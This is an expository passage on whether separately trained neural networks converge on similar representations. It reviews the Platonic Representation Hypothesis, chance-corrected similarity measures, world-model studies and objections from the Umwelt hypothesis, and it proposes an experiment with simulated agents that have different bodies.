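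## What claims of convergent representations can and cannot show

If two networks receive the same low-resolution picture of a key, neither has the key's code, but they may agree closely about everything else in the picture. Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis can cite agreement between networks as evidence that different minds arrive at the same concepts. The strength of that evidence depends on what the networks agree about and why.

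*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind, that neural networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will recover the same world behind them.

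Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation available, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world made up of separate events. Some networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs chosen at random. With enough data and capacity, such a network rates the similarity of two observations, up to a constant, as

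similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b occur together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If a camera and a written record each give every event its own label, these probabilities are the same for both, so the two networks end up with the same similarities. But the caption "a house key" fits keys with thousands of different codes, so the proof does not cover detail that captions leave out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that when inputs lose information, similarity can rise only as far as the shared information and the networks' capacity allow.

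### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs, or matching ones such as a photograph and its caption. Each network turns an input into a long list of numbers, which they treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. To check whether the same inputs lie close together in both spaces, they list each input's k nearest neighbours in each space. The score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all inputs.

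Suppose a vision network processes photographs of six objects, a language network processes their captions, and k is 2.

| Object | Nearest two in the vision network | Nearest two in the language network | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Pear, tennis ball | Pear, butter | 1 |
| Pear | Apple, tennis ball | Apple, butter | 1 |
| Tennis ball | Apple, pear | Racket, apple | 1 |
| Racket | Frying pan, tennis ball | Tennis ball, frying pan | 2 |
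| Frying pan | Racket, butter | Butter, apple | 1 |
| Butter | Frying pan, pear | Frying pan, apple | 1 |

The networks share 7 of 12 neighbours, which gives a score of 0.58, compared with an average of 0.4 for two unrelated networks. That baseline is high because each list contains two of only five other objects.

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision networks on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, scoring each pair of networks by the fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that they shared. The chance score is about 0.01. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision networks, but the highest score was 0.16, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. The paper leaves open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks were more alike.

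### Correcting for size

Larger networks get higher scores partly for reasons unrelated to what they have learned, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One reason is width, the number of values in each layer's representation. A common measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for its average when the inputs are paired at random:

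chance CKA = √(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs, and D₁ and D₂ are the two networks' effective numbers of dimensions. With 1,024 inputs and 300 effective dimensions in each network, chance alone gives a CKA of about 0.29. The chance score for shared neighbours stays at about 0.01 however wide the networks are.

Greater depth also raises the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs to compare, while two 10-layer networks have 100, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100.

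Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions among the photographs and repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. They set a threshold that about 95% of the shuffled scores do not exceed, count only the similarity above it, and rescale the result so that a perfect match still scores 1. With a threshold of 0.40, a raw score of 0.50 becomes (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.17.

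Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears, but that networks do become more alike in which inputs they place near each other. The networks did not become more alike in how far apart they place those neighbours.

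Gröger and colleagues call agreement about neighbours "local", where neighbours are inputs that are close together in a network's representation, not in physical space. Photographs of two keys on different continents can be neighbours, while a key and the lock it is in may be far apart in the representation. Their result therefore does not show that networks share near detail.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. They compared each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Larger networks generally had more of these links in common, even after the correction. Agreement about distances was much weaker. When a 1% difference in the length of a shared link reduced its weight to 37%, the scores for neighbours and trees fell to 5.8% and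 5.5% of their original values. Such a strict rule would lower the scores of almost any two networks. The trend with size also flattened, which is more informative because it suggests that larger networks do not agree much better about distances.

Shi and colleagues dispute both conclusions about global structure. A spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the networks shared, so the tree result mostly repeats the neighbour result. They also found that the correction can reverse a trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85, although the family had only three sizes. When they fixed the layers in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of four families. They regard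 global convergence as an open question.

Even the trend in shared neighbours depends on how researchers process the representations before comparing them. At a middle layer in the BLOOMZ family, the correlation between model size and shared neighbours was 0.84 when Shi and colleagues limited extreme values as Huh and colleagues had done, but −0.92 when they only scaled each representation to the same length.

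*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that nobody can settle the convergence hypothesis without first saying which differences between two representations do not matter. If any linear transformation is allowed, a network with more dimensions than there are test inputs can usually match any other network exactly, which makes convergence trivial. If all distances must be equal, networks of different designs will almost never match. The best evidence so far is for a form of convergence between these extremes, in which vision and language networks share many more neighbours than chance would produce.

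### Networks that predict the results of actions

A world model has to predict what an action will do, whereas matching photographs to captions involves no action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models also grow more alike. In each model, a pretrained encoder, kept fixed, turned camera images into numbers, and a predictor learned how those numbers would change after each action. The encoders differed, but the predictors had the same design and training objective.

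The models learned five simulated tasks: moving through a maze, getting past a wall, pushing a T-shaped block, handling a rope, and handling a pile of loose material. Three kinds of encoder (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) were transformers, the design behind most language models. A fourth, ResNet, was an older kind of image network. The researchers chose the model with the smallest DINOv2 encoder as a reference because it planned well, and measured how many neighbours the other predictors shared with it during training.

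Predictors built on the transformer encoders became more similar to the reference in most tasks, while the one built on ResNet stayed far from it. Similarity usually fell early in training, as the predictors transformed the encoders' output, and then often rose again, so it did not simply come from the encoders. With longer training it sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes levelled off.

At least in the maze, models with rather different representations could plan about equally well, so similarity was also partly independent of success. The ResNet model was the least similar to the reference, yet it reached its goal 76% of the time. The three larger DINOv2 models, which were the most similar, succeeded 72–74% of the time.

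Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small connecting networks. In the maze, the combined models succeeded 72–90% of the time. In the wall task, combinations of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded 62–64% of the time in either order. Combinations that began with MAE almost never succeeded, although the MAE model alone succeeded more than half the time. This is better evidence of compatibility than shared neighbours, because the second half of the predictor has to use the first half's output. But the connecting networks had to learn a translation, so the original representations were not interchangeable.

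The study shows that different visual starting points can lead to similar predictors. It cannot show whether different agents would converge, because within each task every model had the same body, available actions and training objective. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) goes a little further by comparing networks with different training goals. Representations learned through action in BabyAI, a simple simulated world, were structured similarly to those of language and vision models. But the study used only one environment, with a few discrete actions and a small vocabulary, and did not test whether the networks used their representations in the same way.

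### From similar networks to natural concepts

An argument from these findings to the natural abstraction hypothesis needs several steps:

1. Separately trained networks represent the same inputs in similar ways.
2. They do so because the world has a limited set of good summaries, not because the networks have similar data and designs.
3. Minds that work at other scales, with other senses and bodies, would find the same summaries.
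4. The shared summaries keep what matters far away and leave out near detail.
5. Networks that represent something similarly also use it as the same concept.

The measurements support the first step to a limited extent. None of the other steps follows from it.

#### Shared data and design

Networks can have similar representations before they have learned anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The untrained models' similarity must come from the networks' design and the inputs, and training reduced it. A CKA of 0.612 between trained models is therefore weak evidence that they have discovered the same facts about the world.

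Shared training data can also make networks' representations similar. To train today's vision and language networks, researchers drew heavily on the same internet, where people photograph and describe many of the same things. Two networks could represent a racket and a tennis ball as related because both learned from what people chose to put together.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative explanation that predicts both the agreement and its limits. It proposes that systems become similar to the extent that they share senses, available actions, goals, resources and surroundings. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Sight, touch and a bat's echoes all reveal solid obstacles, so very different animals may represent obstacles. But bees also see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that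 people cannot see. On this view, many differences between minds are useful adaptations rather than signs that one mind is less developed.

This claim is much like the comparison of sharks and dolphins in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, and it fits the variety of animal senses well. But it is hard to refute after the fact, because any two systems have some constraints in common. Testing it properly would require specifying in advance which constraints matter and how much similarity they should produce.

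#### Shared human scale

Most pictures and sentences in these data sets also show or describe things at the human scale. People photograph objects they can see, in visible light, from places where they can stand. They write about events that last long enough for them to notice. A network trained on this material gets a lot of information about chairs and dogs, and very little about the motion of molecules or the slow drift of continents. Agreement among such networks may show only that good summaries exist at our scale.

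Adding satellite images, microscope slides and other scientific data would widen the range of data, but people would still have chosen the instruments, the resolution and the subjects. Agreement between networks therefore cannot establish what a mind with very different instruments would learn, though the resulting patterns may still be real.

There is good evidence that representations converge for more than everyday objects. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models that process molecules, materials or proteins. Some received text codes for molecules and others received the 3D positions of atoms, yet their representations of small molecules were substantially alike. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the best model.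 Atoms are far smaller than anything people see and handle, so shared human scale cannot explain all convergence.

The same study also found that training data influenced the models' similarity more than their design did. When the models processed structures very unlike their training data, nearly all of them produced representations that contained little information. By some measures, these representations were more alike than those for familiar structures, even though the models' predictions were worse. So networks' representations can be similar because they leave out the same differences, just as two people might both describe distant mountains as blue.

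#### Tests without near detail

In a set of 1,024 varied Wikipedia images, each image has few close matches. If only three show cars, those three are likely to be neighbours in any competent network, whatever else the network records about them. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the score for a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 images to 0.008 among 15 million.

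The new neighbours were better matches, but the vision and language networks matched on different features. For a photograph of a car, the vision network might find another car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make of car. Two vision networks, or two language networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the agreement between vision and language networks was stable. Koepke and colleagues concluded that these networks share broad categories but organise the detail within them differently.

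Shi and colleagues point out that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer to the original image, so the test compares finer distinctions. Their measurements also show that the size of the fall depends on the kind of network. As a collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical score for a vision network paired with a language model fell by about 90%. Scores for pairs of vision networks typically fell by more than half. Scores for pairs of language models that had the same design but started training from different random values hardly fell at all.

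More detailed captions reduced the difference between vision and language networks, but only up to 100–250 words. When Koepke and colleagues compared only images within one category, such as a single breed of dog, vision and language networks still agreed 77–85% as well as pairs of vision networks did. That is more agreement about detail than the fall in shared neighbours suggests. It is also consistent with the earlier finding that language models can recover some facts about the senses much better than others.

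Even 15 million web pictures are a poor test of whether networks share the detail a locksmith uses, because few of them show the same lock with different pins. A direct test could use 1,000 pictures of one opened lock that differ only in the heights of its pins. Networks that don't represent the pins should score near chance on this test, even if their representations of Wikipedia images match closely. Without such tests, high scores on web pictures could come from networks that represent this detail in the same way, represent it differently, or have all discarded it.

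#### Similar representations with different uses

The philosophical objection is that similarity does not determine what a representation is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem raised by Jerry Fodor, a critic of Gibson's theory. Suppose an internal state normally occurs when an animal sees a dog, but also occurs when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the animal has mistaken the horse for a dog, or it might represent "dog or horse in poor light", in which case the animal has made no mistake. Finding a second animal with the same pattern of responses would not help settle which of these the state represents.

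Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on what the rest of the system does with the state, so researchers should study representations in the context of a task. They see the correction for chance as a practical example of their concern. It removes accidental similarity but cannot solve Fodor's problem, because two networks could have states far more similar than chance predicts and still use them differently. D.F. could use a slot's angle to post a card through it but could not report the angle, which shows how much can depend on use even within one brain.

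*Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) represented their inputs similarly but disagreed in their reasoning. Experiments with world models give some evidence in the other direction. When one model's earlier layers were joined to another's later layers, the combined model could often plan.

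*On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) examines the possibility that agents can work together without having the same representations. Two robots carrying a table could keep it level by tracking only their positions relative to each other. To get it through a doorway, they would also need to know where they are relative to the door, but one could find the door by sight and the other by touch. Their success would then show little more than that their representations are compatible for this task.

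### An experiment with different bodies

The experiment proposed earlier varied which details are useful and which spread. Another could keep the world the same and vary the agents. The world could be a simulated yard full of boxes. Each box has four independent details, all equally easy to see: the height of its sides, their coating, the shape of its latch and the setting of a dial. The dial sets the speed of a cart on the far side of the yard, while the other three affect nothing beyond the box.

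The researchers would vary three things about the agents:

- **Body:** Walkers have legs and need to know a box's height before they climb it. Crawlers stick to surfaces and need to know the coating.
- **Goal:** Some agents earn points for climbing onto boxes, and others for opening them, which requires knowing the shape of the latch.
- **Range of action:** Some can affect only what they touch. Others can also earn points by stopping the distant cart at the right moment, for which they need to know its speed.

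These choices give eight groups. For a crawler that climbs and can affect only what it touches, three simple accounts predict different representations.

| Detail | If distance decides | If the agent's own use decides | If all capable networks converge on a full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coating | No | Yes | Yes |
| Height | No | No | Yes |
| Latch | No | No | Yes |
| Dial | Yes | No | Yes |

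It would be no surprise if this crawler represented the coating, since it cannot climb reliably otherwise. If it did not represent the dial, that would not refute Wentworth, who expects narrow agents to use only some natural abstractions. The experiment would be more informative once the researchers gave every group larger networks and hundreds of goals, without changing its body or range. The groups' needs would then overlap more, and the researchers could record which details the groups came to share and in what order.

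Bodies also affect what agents see, because crawlers and walkers go to different places, so all agents should receive images from the same fixed cameras. The researchers could also train a second network for each agent, only to predict the next image in that agent's recordings. If these second networks differed between walkers and crawlers as much as the agents' own networks did, the recordings could explain the difference without any effect of acting.

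The researchers would choose the layers and the method of comparison in advance, and measure each detail using images that differ only in that detail. Untrained networks would show how much similarity comes from the design alone, and agents from the same group with different random starting values would show how much to expect from nearly identical training. To test whether an agent also uses a detail, the researchers could change it in the agent's representation, for example from "slippery" to "rough", and see whether the crawler then tries to climb.

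Huh and colleagues' hypothesis suggests that the groups should grow more alike as their networks and range of goals expand. Bosch and colleagues expect differences to remain, because a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not see the world as a person does. If walkers and crawlers came to agree about the dial but still differed about height and coating, the result would support information at a distance as an explanation of what different minds share. If they came to agree about all four details, distance would explain much less of the agreement than the variety of their goals would.
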